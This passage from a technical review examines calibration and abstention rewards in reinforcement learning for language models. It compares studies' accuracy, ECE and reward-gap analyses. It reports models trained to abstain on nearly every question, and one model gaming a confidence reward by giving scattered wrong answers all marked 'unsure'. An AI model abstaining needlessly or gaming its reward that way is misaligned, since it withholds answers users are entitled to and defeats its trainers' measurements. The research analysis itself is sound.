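Damani and colleagues object that rewarding abstention can suppress exploration. Once a model has learned to abstain on difficult questions, it may stop attempting them and so never learn to solve them. This is plausible because abstaining makes correct answers rarer in the training samples. If a model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts and always tries, a group of eight samples contains at least one right answer 83% of the time. If it abstains 95% of the time, that falls to 8%. When the model abstains in all eight samples, it learns nothing from the group, and it can get stuck like the maze network that always retreated.

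They tested the approach by training Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA with a reward of 1 for right answers, 0 for wrong ones and 0.5 for abstaining, so the model again does better to abstain when its chance of being right is below 50%. When told at test time never to abstain, it reached 62.1% accuracy, the same as RLCR and within the margin of error of correctness-only training. On the six other datasets it scored 54%, level with correctness-only training but about two points below RLCR. These figures give the objection little support, at least on the trained task. But HotpotQA is a mild test of the objection, because many of the training questions have missing paragraphs that practice cannot supply.

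The model's calibration was poor, with an ECE of 0.31, not far below the correctness-only model's 0.37. Damani and colleagues explain that the reward teaches a model only whether its confidence is above or below one threshold. This is little help to someone who needs to distinguish a 60% answer from a 95% one.

Wei and colleagues' paper comes closest to a reply in its argument about how GRPO treats abstention. Within a group, an abstention earns less than a right answer and more than a wrong one. They say that training discourages abstaining in any group with at least one right answer, but this is not quite correct. With three right answers, one wrong one and four abstentions, the mean reward is 0.25, so the abstentions are below average and training discourages them. With one right answer, three wrong ones and four abstentions, the mean is −0.25, so training encourages them. In general,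 training discourages abstaining when the share of right answers among a group's attempts exceeds the threshold. This is sensible, but it depends on the model still attempting answers.

Models do sometimes stop answering. When Wei's group replaced the judge with a simple rule-based checker, the model abstained on about 96% of questions and got none of the rest right. A likely reason is that the checker rejected right answers with unexpected wording, so answering rarely earned a reward.

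Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. With m = 20, the model ended up abstaining on every puzzle. With m = 10, it was abstaining on 97% of the easy puzzles by about step 80, but it recovered and was abstaining on only 10% by step 300. Each step used about 1,400 responses to easy puzzles, so even if only 3% of them gave an answer, the model would have had around 40 answers to learn from. On the hard puzzles, the m = 10 model abstained more than 95% of the time throughout training.

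Their retry experiment is a better test of whether such a model has lost the ability to solve the puzzles it skips. The m = 1 model got 77.5% of puzzles right and abstained on 19.5%. When the researchers asked again after each abstention, up to 64 times in all, it got 92.5% right and abstained on 0.5%. So about 79% of its answers to puzzles it had first skipped were right, far above its 50% threshold. The model had been too cautious, but it could still solve most of the puzzles it had skipped. The model trained without a penalty scored about 84%, though with only one try.

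The most direct evidence comes from He and colleagues, who measured accuracy over all eight benchmarks with a target of zero, which tells the model to answer everything. The four-billion-parameter model got 57.4% right, compared with 58.2% after correctness-only training. The larger model got 64.1%, compared with 64.0%. Training to abstain therefore did little or no harm to the models' ability. However, RLEC has a safeguard that fixed penalties lack. A tenth of its training examples had a target of zero and treated abstention as an error, so the model had to keep attempting hard questions.

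## How the weight and the training algorithm set the balance

Even a safe calibration reward, one that never gives a deliberately wrong answer more than an honest attempt, can lower accuracy if training stops before reaching the best policy. Until then, what the model learns depends on how strongly each update favours right answers over wrong ones. Both the weight k and the training algorithm's division of each group's rewards by their standard deviation affect that strength.

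### How the weight changes what a right answer earns

With a Brier term of weight k, the reward gap between a right and a wrong answer at stated confidence c is

1 − k(1 − c)² + kc² = 1 + k(2c − 1)

At 50% confidence the gap is 1 at every weight, the same as under correctness-only training.

| Stated confidence | k = 0 | k = 0.25 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
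| 10% | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 1 | 1.20 | 1.40 | 1.80 |

An answer with success probability p earns an average reward of −kc², the reward for an error, plus p times the gap between the rewards for a correct answer and an error. If training raises p slightly without changing the stated confidence, the average reward rises in proportion to this gap. With k = 1 and a confidence of 10%, the same increase in p adds a fifth as much reward as it would under correctness-only training. At 90% confidence, it adds 1.8 times as much. A well-calibrated model therefore learns less from hard questions and more from questions it already mostly gets right.

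A smaller weight softens the effect because the reward gap between right and wrong answers never falls below 1 − k. A weight of 0.25 therefore preserves at least three quarters of the correctness signal on every question. It also weakens the incentive to state confidence honestly. Stating c when the true probability is p loses k(c − p)² more reward on average than stating p would, so a model that states 95% on answers that are right half the time loses an extra 0.20 per answer at k = 1 and 0.05 at k = 0.25. A smaller weight should therefore slow calibration without changing its target.

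Variation in the gap from question to question matters most. Adam and similar optimisers, which are standard for language models, divide each parameter's update by the typical size of its recent gradients, so a reward that halved every gap would hardly slow training. But a Brier term shrinks some gaps and enlarges others, and the optimiser does not correct for these differences.

### Safe rewards compared on DeepMath

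Tan and colleagues' results allow a rough test because they trained the same model with several safe rewards whose gaps differ, and they did not divide by the standard deviation. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on DeepMath-103K, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, for about 500 updates, sampling eight answers to each question. They then sampled 16 answers to each test question.

Besides the Brier reward, they designed two families of proper rewards with lopsided penalties. An "overconfidence" reward penalizes confidence that is ten points too high less than confidence that is ten points too low, and an "underconfidence" reward does the reverse. The number in a reward's name sets its shape, so Overconfidence-1000 is close to correctness-only training, while Overconfidence-1 is closer to the Brier reward. The Brier-log hybrid, at the underconfident extreme, gives c for a right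 answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, so the gap between them is −ln(1 − c). They also tried a logarithmic score with a weight of 0.19, small enough to be safe at every confidence the model could state. All these rewards are scaled so that a right answer at full confidence receives about 1 and a wrong one at zero confidence about 0.

The table shows each reward's gap next to accuracy on the easiest third of DeepMath. A typical confidence of 40% is plausible, since correctness-only training reached between 39% and 53% accuracy on the three difficulty levels.

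| Reward | Gap at 40% | Gap at 10% | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence-1000 | 1.01 | 0.78 | 52.6% |
| Correctness only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 53.1% |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 53.2% |
| Logarithmic, weight 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 53.3% |
| Overconfidence-1 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 52.1% |
| Brier, weight 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 51.1% |
| Underconfidence-1 | 0.73 | 0.17 | 51.9% |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 49.5% |
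| Brier-log hybrid | 0.51 | 0.11 | 33.1% |

Accuracy tends to fall as the gap narrows, with some small reversals. Tan and colleagues do not compare the two, so this pattern is an inference from one model and one dataset, with a single run per reward. It also assumes that the model's confidence is about 40%. The size of the accuracy loss does not closely match how much the gap narrows. Accuracy drops by 16 points between the last two rows, where the gap narrows by only 0.14, and Overconfidence-4 loses no accuracy even though its gap at 10% confidence is a third of the normal gap.

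The hybrid's steep drop may have to do with how training starts. The model is overconfident at first, and a wrong answer at 95% confidence carries a penalty of 2.05 under the hybrid, compared with 0.90 under the Brier reward. The model can reduce that penalty much faster by lowering its stated confidence than by getting better at mathematics. Once its confidence is low, right answers receive little more reward than wrong ones.

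Tan and colleagues offer a related explanation. In the starting model, less confident answers are also less often right. A heavy penalty on confident errors makes the model give more of these answers, which leaves fewer right answers to learn from. Consistent with this, accuracy in their DeepMath training curves generally rises more slowly towards the underconfident end. This explanation concerns how many right answers appear in training, while the reward gap concerns how much each one counts, and both could be true. Neither implies a lower maximum accuracy, so longer training might close part of the difference.

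### Whether the pattern holds elsewhere

On BigMath, whose problems are mostly easier, the same model shows almost no loss. On the hardest third, correctness-only training reached 32.3%, the Brier reward 31.2% and the hybrid 31.7%. A calibrated model would state roughly 30% on these questions, where the hybrid's gap is only 0.36, so the reward gap alone would predict a bigger difference. Still, when Tan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on BigMath, the hybrid took the longest of the safe rewards to reach a given accuracy. (All of those runs later collapsed, whatever the reward.)

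The best support comes from Qwen3-4B on a modified version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs. The Brier reward did not reduce accuracy on easy questions but reduced it by a few points on the others, as expected if the gap is smaller at low confidence.

| Needed paragraphs present | Correctness only | Brier, weight 1 | Brier-log hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 66.6% | 66.4% | 65.9% |
| One | 43.4% | 39.8% | 39.1% |
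| Neither | 21.3% | 18.9% | 18.1% |

Much of this loss comes from questions the model declined to answer, which count as wrong. With neither paragraph present, the model abstained on 27% of questions before training, 6% after correctness-only training and 25% after training with the Brier reward. Tan and colleagues suspect that abstention explains part of the general fall in accuracy. Abstention may persist because the Brier reward gives the model much less incentive to attempt an answer. An attempt with a 20% chance of success and honestly stated confidence earns on average 0.20 more than "unknown" at 0% confidence under the correctness reward, but only 0.04 more under the Brier reward.

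Gemma 4 E2B, a small model from Google, was an exception on the same dataset. With neither paragraph present, its accuracy was higher with the Brier reward (21.0%) than after correctness-only training (16.9%).

A small gap does not always stop learning. In three HotpotQA runs, including one with the Brier reward, Qwen2.5-3B's average confidence settled at about 10% for hundreds of updates. The model was probably using a scale of 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 100. In one response, it wrote that its answer came directly from a source, then gave its confidence as "10". The gap at that confidence is 0.2 under the Brier reward, yet training accuracy kept improving. The problem mostly disappeared when the researchers repeated the runs, and their main results come from the repeats.

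### What dividing by the standard deviation does

Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, a step the DeepMath runs left out, and this division changes what the weight controls. For example, if a model makes eight attempts at a question, all wrong, four with a stated confidence of 90% and four with 10%, the confident attempts receive −0.81k and the hesitant ones −0.01k, where k is the weight. The mean is −0.41k and the standard deviation is 0.40k. Without the division, the advantages are −0.40k and +0.40k, so a weight of 0.1 produces an update a tenth as strong as a weight of 1. With the division, k cancels, as the size of the penalty did in abstention training, and the advantages are −1 and +1 at any weight.

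Groups like this are common on hard questions. If the success probability is 5%, two thirds of groups of eight contain no right answer. In correctness-only training, these groups produce no update. Once the reward includes a calibration term, the division turns them into full-strength updates that depend only on confidence but apply to the whole response, including the reasoning. Lowering k from 1 to 0.1 to protect accuracy does not change these updates. The same is true of groups in which all eight attempts are right.

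Dividing by the group's standard deviation helps accuracy in a different case, when all attempts state the same low confidence. Suppose two of the eight attempts are right and all eight state 10%. At k = 1, the right attempts receive 0.19 and the wrong ones −0.01. Without the division, the advantages are +0.15 and −0.05, compared with +0.75 and −0.25 under correctness-only training. With the division, they are +1.73 and −0.58 under both rewards, so low confidence no longer weakens the signal.

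In most groups, both the outcomes and the stated confidences vary, and the weight still has some influence. In the group used earlier, the two correct attempts and three of the wrong ones have a stated confidence of 95%, and the other three wrong ones have 20%. The table shows the advantages after the division.

| Weight k | Right, 95% | Wrong, 95% | Wrong, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
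| 0.25 | +1.70 | −0.79 | −0.35 |
| 0.5 | +1.64 | −0.93 | −0.16 |
| 1 | +1.49 | −1.08 | +0.09 |

At any weight below about 0.8, training discourages the hesitant wrong answers as well as the confident ones.

The weight matters more when right answers are rare and carry low confidence. Suppose one of eight attempts is right with 10% confidence, four are wrong with 10% confidence and three are wrong with 60% confidence. At k = 1, their respective advantages are +1.54, +0.53 and −1.22, so the four low-confidence wrong attempts together are reinforced more than the right one. At k = 0.25, the advantages are +2.62, −0.24 and −0.55, so only the right attempt is reinforced. DCPO avoids this problem by using separate advantages.

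### When the probability is the answer

Dividing by the standard deviation can also distort the stated confidence. The clearest evidence comes from forecasting, where the answer is just a probability and all attempts at a question are scored against the same outcome. Suppose an event happens 70% of the time, and in each group half the attempts state 70% and half state 80%. The Brier rewards are as follows.

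| Stated probability | Event happens | Event does not happen | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| 80% | −0.04 | −0.64 | −0.22 |

The honest forecast is slightly better on average, because the loss it avoids when the event doesn't happen outweighs the small extra loss it takes, more often, when the event does happen. But after the division, the better half of each group gets +1 and the worse half gets −1, so the size of the loss no longer counts. The 80% forecasts land in the better half whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time, so their average advantage is +0.4. Training therefore moves the model towards 80%, and then towards 90% for the same reason.

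Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, derive the general result. If r(c, 1) and r(c, 0) are the rewards for stating c when the event does and does not happen, the expected advantage in a large group is approximately

p[r(c, 1) − μ₁]/σ₁ + (1 − p)[r(c, 0) − μ₀]/σ₀

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards under each outcome. Without the two divisions, this is the true advantage. When the forecasts cluster above 50%, σ₀ is larger than σ₁, so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than the reward for being right. The more overconfident the model becomes, the stronger the bias.

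The first test used 10,000 artificial yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate. A minimal model learned to choose one of 99 probabilities for each category, with the logarithmic score as its reward. Under standard GRPO, it learned to forecast 1% for every category with a true rate below one half and 99% for every category above, with an ECE of 0.24. Without the division, the ECE was 0.002. Accuracy, counting a forecast above 50% as a yes, was 75% in both cases.

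In the second experiment, which used results from a laboratory screen, Qwen3-4B predicted whether reducing one gene's activity would strongly affect a group of other genes. The outcome was much the same on genes kept out of training.

| Algorithm | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
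| PPO | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other attempts in the group, and PPO subtracts a second network's estimate of the expected reward. Neither divides by the group's standard deviation. All four algorithms limited the size of each update by clipping, so clipping does not explain the overconfidence. The training runs all used the logarithmic score. For the Brier score, Bereket and Leskovec calculated the advantages without training a model and found the same bias.

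The result should carry over to question answering when all attempts at a question have the same outcome. If many questions look alike to the model, and it gets 70% of them right on every attempt and the rest wrong on every attempt, dividing by the standard deviation favours stating 80% confidence over 70%, as in the forecasting example. When a question has both right and wrong attempts, the correctness reward supplies most of the standard deviation, so the bias is probably smaller. Tan and colleagues dropped the division to avoid this bias.

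### Noisy targets

A single outcome contains little information about a probability. If an event has a 60% chance, stating 60% earns 0.01 more reward on average under the Brier score than stating 70%. But it earns 0.07 less when the event happens and 0.13 more when it does not, so the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.10. It takes nearly 100 such outcomes for the average difference to be as large as its standard error. In forecasting, sampling more attempts at the same question does not help, because they are all scored against the same outcome.

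In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to estimate each team's chance of winning during American football games. They report that rewarding the model against the actual result failed because a single result is a noisy target and because the updates corrupted the model's written reasoning. They replaced the result with the share of past games that a team had won from a similar position, and they kept the updates away from the reasoning by either masking it or having the model predict without reasoning. The version without reasoning became as well calibrated as the betting market. However, a simple lookup table reached the same Brier score, so the model had learned the target well but added nothing measurable to it.

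Noise probably doesn't fully explain such failures. A single outcome equals the true probability on average, so noise should slow learning without biasing it. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on the outcomes of real-world events with proper scoring rules, and its Brier score on forecasting benchmarks improved. Turtel's earlier paper, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), also rewards each forecast with the negative Brier score against one outcome. A steady loss of calibration suggests another cause as well, such as the damage to reasoning that Singh's group describes or the bias from group normalisation.

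In question answering, each attempt has its own outcome, so the group's accuracy is a less noisy target than a single outcome. If the success probability is 60%, the standard deviation is 0.49 for a single outcome and 0.17 for the average of eight. But the average is the same for every attempt, so training on it cannot teach the model which of its answers to trust. In Ma and colleagues' tests of DCPO, the single outcome gave better calibration than group accuracy, so losing this information evidently did more harm than the noise. Averaging loses less information in forecasting, where all attempts concern the same event.

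More data does not average away the effect of wrong labels. If a checking program reverses 5% of its verdicts at random, an answer that is certainly right will be marked right only 95% of the time, so stating 95% confidence will get the best expected result under any proper score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows that, in such a case, stating the true probability no longer gets the best expected logarithmic score, and a few mislabelled near-certainties dominate the total. The Brier score has the same bias, but the effect is much smaller. For this answer, stating 99.9% instead of 95% worsens the expected logarithmic score by 0.15 and the expected Brier score by 0.002. This is a practical reason to prefer a bounded score whenever the grading is imperfect.

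### What the weight sweeps found

Wang and colleagues, who developed RLCM, varied the weight of a Brier term and measured accuracy and ECE. Changing the weight traded accuracy against calibration, and no setting consistently improved both. They conclude that matching confidence to a target is a brittle way to combine calibration with learning to reason. But their version of GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so the weight had no effect on groups whose attempts were all right or all wrong, and part of the trade-off could come from the algorithm.

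RLCM's own reward for confidence gaps was much less sensitive to its weight. Over weights from 0.05 to 0.5, accuracy on the 2024 AIME stayed between 48.2% and 50.0% and ECE between 0.061 and 0.077. Those ranges are small enough to be mostly noise. The sweep shows that a light calibration term is harmless over a tenfold range of weights. But these weights are only 0.025 to 0.25 on RLCR's scale, so the sweep doesn't show how RLCM would perform at RLCR's strength.

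Cui and colleagues found a sharper limit with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They varied the weight of their ranking term from 0 to 0.5. Accuracy was highest at 0.2, and larger weights made both accuracy and ECE worse. With the ranking weight fixed at 0.2, they varied the weight of the penalty for staying confident when the image is damaged. Raising it from 0 to 0.3 lowered ECE from 0.340 to 0.284 but also lowered accuracy from 65.6% to 63.4%. At 0.4, accuracy fell further to 58.9% and ECE rose.

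The drop between weights of 0.3 and 0.4 is larger than the total drop up to 0.3, so a developer could not have predicted it from the smaller weights. Cui and colleagues attribute it to unstable training. Group normalisation may also contribute, because this penalty does not depend on whether an answer is right. A larger penalty adds variation to the rewards, which increases the standard deviation they are divided by, so correctness contributes less to the advantage.

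*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) fixed the weight of the confidence reward at 1 and varied the weight of correctness. The model being trained samples ten answers to each question and marks each one "sure" or "unsure", where "unsure" counts as abstaining. A second model groups answers with the same meaning. The confidence reward is 1 if an answer marked "sure" belongs to a group of at least five, or if an answer marked "unsure" belongs to a smaller group.

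With a correctness weight of zero, the model abstained on almost everything, because it could collect the full confidence reward by giving scattered wrong answers and marking them all "unsure". A combined score for answering known questions and abstaining on unknown ones rose with the correctness weight and was highest at weights above 1, which correspond to k below 1 in RLCR. An and Xu suggest that correctness needs the extra weight because its reward is harder to earn.

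A model can earn nearly all of their confidence reward whether it is usually right or usually wrong. In principle, then, even a tiny correctness weight should make accurate answers the best policy. But larger weights kept helping, which suggests that the balance affects how training proceeds as well as which policy is best.

### Choosing and testing a weight

The choice of algorithm comes before the choice of weight, because if the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, lowering k has no effect on questions the model always fails. Those are often the questions a developer is trying to protect. Dropping the division lets k affect every group and removes the bias towards overconfidence, but it also exposes training to the shrinking reward gap, which the developer then has to manage.

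With a Brier term, every question keeps at least 1 − k of its correctness signal, so a developer who wants to keep at least half can set k to 0.5 or less. The developer can also change the shape of the reward. On Tan and colleagues' datasets, ECE and the Brier score generally improved from correctness-only training up to about Overconfidence-4 and then levelled off, and Overconfidence-4 lost no accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems. A milder reward than RLCR's may therefore achieve most of the calibration gain. Tan and colleagues did not test a Brier weight between 0 and 1, so it is unclear whether k = 0.25 or 0.5 would do as well.

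A fair test would train models with the same prompt at several weights, such as 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The model trained at weight 0 should also state its confidence, so that the output format cannot explain a difference in accuracy. The test should measure accuracy separately on questions the starting model rarely, sometimes and usually solves, because an average can hide a loss on the hard ones. Detecting a one-percentage-point difference when accuracy is near 50% takes about 20,000 independent answers per model, as well as repeated training runs. Reading some responses would also help show whether an average confidence of 10% reflects real doubt or a misread scale.

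The test should record accuracy throughout training as well as at the end. If the k = 1 model reaches the others' accuracy with more training, the calibration reward has slowed training. If it levels off below them, extra training will not recover the accuracy, and the weight has to come down.

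## Why accuracy comparisons of the same reward disagree

Damani and colleagues found that adding the Brier term lowered accuracy by less than one point on the trained tasks. Other groups have since trained models with RLCR, usually as a baseline for their own method, and most found larger losses. Ma and colleagues compared RLCR with DCPO, and Wang and colleagues compared it with RLCM. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compared it with a reward that also uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning.

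### The reruns side by side

In every RLCR run below, the model wrote its confidence next to its answer. The fourth column shows how each team obtained a confidence from the correctness-only model, which matters because asking a model for its confidence can change its answers. "Division" means the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation. Accuracy is an average over the benchmarks for the trained task.

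| Study and model | Training data | Algorithm | Confidence of the correctness-only model | Correctness only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | DeepScaler (mathematics) | GRPO with division | Token probabilities | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| The same two models | DeepScaler | GRPO with division | Stated | 57.4% | 56.5% |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | PrimeIntellect (programming) | GRPO with division | Not specified | 51.4% | 48.2% |
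| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | DeepScaler | GRPO with division | Not specified | 64.3% | 59.8% |
| Ma and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | DeepScaler | GRPO with division | Not specified | 14.1% | 10.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, distilled Qwen-7B | GRPO-LEAD (mathematics) | GRPO with division | Separate probe | 62.1% | 61.0% |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B | Big-Math | GRPO | Several methods, same accuracy | 56.9% | 54.8% |
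| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | GRPO | Not specified | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B | Big-Math | GRPO | Several methods, same accuracy | 66.6% | 66.0% |
| Lee and Lee, distilled Llama-8B | Big-Math | GRPO | Not specified | 59.5% | 52.1% |

RLCR has the lower accuracy in all nine pairs of trained models in the table. If the added term had no effect, chance would produce this result about once in 512 times, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the direction of the results. But a bias common to all three studies could produce the same pattern, and there are at least two possible sources of such a bias. The RLCR models had to write a confidence, while some or all of the correctness-only models did not. Each team was also testing its own method, so it had less reason to tune RLCR carefully.

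The size of the loss is much less consistent. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 40.0% to 32.8% in Ma's runs, even when both models stated a confidence, and from 47.9% to 47.3% in Wang's. In Ma's runs, accuracy also fell from 32.0% to 26.7% on version 5 of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems.

Different starting models cannot fully explain the disagreement, because two of the studies used the same one, Qwen3-8B. In both, it solved about 43% of the 2024 AIME problems after correctness-only training, but after RLCR it solved 32.8% in Ma's study and 40% in Lee and Lee's. The correctness-only scores also differ on other tests. On MATH-500, the model scored 90.4% in Ma's study and 63% in Lee and Lee's, while on the 2023 AMC contest it scored 76.1% in Ma's and 90% in Lee and Lee's. These gaps are far larger than any effect of the reward. They presumably come from differences in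 the training data, prompts, length limits and answer-checking programs, so an accuracy from one study is not a usable baseline for another.

### What asking for a confidence costs

Ma and colleagues tested their correctness-only model in two ways. In the first test, they computed its confidence from token probabilities. In the second, they added an instruction for the model to write a confidence after its answer, as the RLCR model did.

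| Benchmark | Correctness only, no stated confidence | Correctness only, stated confidence | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 90.4% | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 42.5% | 40.0% | 32.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.2% | 28.3% | 24.1% |
| AMC 2023 | 76.1% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| AMC 2024 | 63.9% | 58.9% | 60.5% |
| Average | 60.4% | 57.4% | 56.5% |

RLCR is 3.9 points behind the first version of the baseline and 0.9 points behind the second. Compared with the second, it is ahead on three of the five benchmarks and behind only on the two AIME contests. Asking for a confidence seems to account for three quarters of the apparent loss.

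The instruction to state a confidence can affect the answer even though the confidence comes last, because the model reads the instruction before it starts to reason. The instruction had a similar effect before any reinforcement learning, lowering average accuracy from 49.0% to 46.4%. Ni and colleagues saw accuracy drop 3.6 points when they asked their own correctness-only model for a confidence.

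The second baseline is unfair in the opposite direction. According to the appendix of Ma's paper, the correctness-only model trained on the original problems, while the RLCR and DCPO models trained with the confidence instruction in the prompt. The 57.4% therefore comes from a model tested with an instruction it had not been trained with. A correctness-only model trained with the instruction might well recover the lost accuracy.

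DCPO comes close to the missing baseline, because its answer tokens receive only the correctness reward and its prompt contains the instruction to state a confidence. It averaged 60.8%, which suggests that a model can learn to state a confidence without losing accuracy, and that the Brier term lowered RLCR's accuracy by about four points. But in Ni's rerun, DCPO scored below even the correctness-only model that had to state a confidence, so the two studies disagree about whether training can recover the accuracy lost to the instruction. On the averages in Ma's study, the loss from the Brier term could be from about one point to about four.

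The other reruns also don't separate the effect of asking for a written confidence from the effect of the reward. Wang's group used a probe to read the correctness-only model's confidence, so that model wrote no number, while the RLCR model did. When they added a Brier term on the probe's confidence, with a twentieth of RLCR's weight, it caused no clear loss of accuracy. The lack of a written confidence could explain that result, but the low weight could explain it just as well. Lee and Lee list the same accuracy for their correctness-only model however they extract its confidence, so their figures don't show whether asking for a confidence changes accuracy.

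The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls RLCR a "drop-in replacement" for the correctness reward. The formula is easy to swap, but using RLCR also changes the prompt and output format, and no rerun tested these changes separately from the reward during training.

### How much of the difference could be noise

A score on n problems, with one answer to each, has a standard error of

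√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the accuracy. For 40% accuracy on the 30 problems of one year's AIME, this is 8.9 points. The calculation treats the problems as a random sample of all similar problems, so it indicates how far the score might move on another contest of the same kind.

Comparing two models on the same 30 problems is less uncertain, because both are tested on the same easy and hard ones. Ma's group sampled four answers to each problem, so the fall from 40.0% to 32.8% means that correct answers dropped from 48 out of 120 to about 39. If we treat the problems as fixed, the sampling of answers gives this difference a standard error of at most 6.2 points, so the 7.2-point fall is not strong evidence of a loss in accuracy. For differences in the five-benchmark average, the standard error is at most 2.2 points. The 3.9-point gap is nearly twice that, and the 0.9-point gap is less than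 half of it.

Wang's group sampled 32 answers to each AIME problem, so its sampling error is much smaller. The difference on the 2024 AIME is about six correct answers out of 960. Any loss there is small, at least for the two models the group trained. But in the group's test of weighted voting, which had a limit of 8,000 tokens, the average gap in single-attempt accuracy was 4.0 points instead of 1.1, and the paper does not explain the change.

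The way a study averages its benchmarks can also exaggerate a difference. Lee and Lee give their five test sets equal weight, although GSM8K has 1,319 problems and the AIME has 30. Their largest loss is 7.4 points, for the distilled Llama model. On the 2023 AMC, that model's right answers fell from 28 to 18 out of 40, and under equal weighting this drop accounts for 5 of the 7.4 points.

The last column below instead counts every problem equally. Its values are approximate because the published accuracies for each test set are rounded to whole points.

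| Model trained on Big-Math | Change with RLCR, test sets weighted equally | Change with RLCR, problems weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −2.0 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| Distilled Llama-8B | −7.4 | −2.7 |

With nearly 2,900 problems, the standard error of each difference in the last column is a little over one point. The loss for the Llama model still stands out, but the other two are indistinguishable from zero. (Counting problems equally has a drawback too: GSM8K and Big-Math, where most answers are right, dominate the total, so a loss confined to hard problems would barely register.)

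Some results are harder to dismiss as sampling noise. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, RLCR lowered accuracy from 64% to 57% for Lee and Lee's Qwen2.5-7B and from 36.3% to 28.8% for Ma's Llama model. Each drop is more than twice its standard error, even without accounting for both models in each comparison having answered the same problems. But these are two of the larger drops among dozens of comparisons, and a few drops this large would appear by chance.

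### What paired tests and repeated training would add

A paired test uses only the problems that exactly one of the two models solves. Suppose model A solves 12 of 30 problems and model B solves 10, with four solved only by A and two only by B. The other 24 provide no evidence about which model is better. If the models were equally good, each of the six disagreements would be equally likely to favour either one, so the difference would have a standard error of √6, or 2.4 problems. This is 8.2 percentage points, compared with 12.4 if the two scores came from separate sets of problems. The observed difference of two problems is still well within chance, but pairing makes the test more sensitive without requiring more problems.

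The papers from Ma's, Wang's and Lee's groups do not report such a test, and readers cannot run one because the groups publish only total scores for each benchmark.

Even a perfect test would compare only two particular trained models, and the results of training vary randomly with the order of the questions and the answers the model samples. To separate the effect of the reward from this variation, researchers have to train several models with each reward, using different random seeds. Ma's group, Wang's group, and Lee and Lee did not repeat the training, though Ma's group repeated the sampling of test answers four times. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* is an exception among studies of calibration rewards, since it pools results over three seeds.

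Lee and Lee's method, RL-ARC, gives a rough idea of how much training runs vary. It keeps the full RLCR reward but asks the model for its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. If the answer is right, the reward falls by 0.4 times the squared difference between the two confidences. If the answer is wrong, it falls by 0.15 times the square of the reasoning confidence. With a reasoning confidence of 60%, for example, a right answer given with 90% confidence loses an extra 0.036, and a wrong answer loses an extra 0.054. These are small changes to a reward that ranges from −1 to 1.

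With these settings, Qwen2.5-7B scored 56.5% on mathematics, against 54.8% for RLCR and 56.9% for correctness-only training. Lee and Lee present this as a way to reduce the loss of accuracy. They also trained the model with other weights for the two penalties:

| Weight, wrong answers | Weight, right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (RLCR) | 0 (RLCR) | 54.8% |
| 0.08 | 0.20 | 55.9% |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 54.1% |
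| 0.15 | 0.40 | 56.5% |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 57.6% |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 54.3% |
| 0.60 | 0.08 | 56.0% |

Accuracy has no clear relation to the weights. Between the second and third rows, both weights rise slightly and accuracy falls by 1.8 points, but after the next small increase it rises by 2.4. The simplest explanation is that much of this variation is noise from training and testing. If so, the seven runs' standard deviation of 1.3 points implies a standard error of about 1.8 points for the difference between any two runs. RLCR's 2.0-point deficit against correctness-only training is barely larger than that. One of the seven runs, whose reward contains the whole RLCR reward, was more accurate than correctness-only training.

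### Question difficulty and training data

A Brier term weakens the incentive to answer correctly when the stated confidence is low, so RLCR would be expected to lose the most accuracy on hard questions. Ma's results for Qwen3-8B fit this. AIME scores fell sharply, while MATH-500 scores hardly changed. On programming benchmarks, accuracy fell by 5.3 points on LiveCodeBench version 5 but only 1.3 on HumanEval+, where the model solves over 90% of the problems. Ma's group also observed that the RLCR model's stated confidences clustered near 0% and 100%, and at 0% a correct answer earns the same reward as a wrong one.

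The pattern does not hold elsewhere. For Qwen3-14B, Ma's largest drop was 6.7 points, on the 2024 AMC, where the correctness-only model solved 70% of the problems. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell by only 3.3 points. In Wang's rerun, RLCR lost more accuracy on the AMC (3.4 points) than on either AIME (0.6 and 1.5 points).

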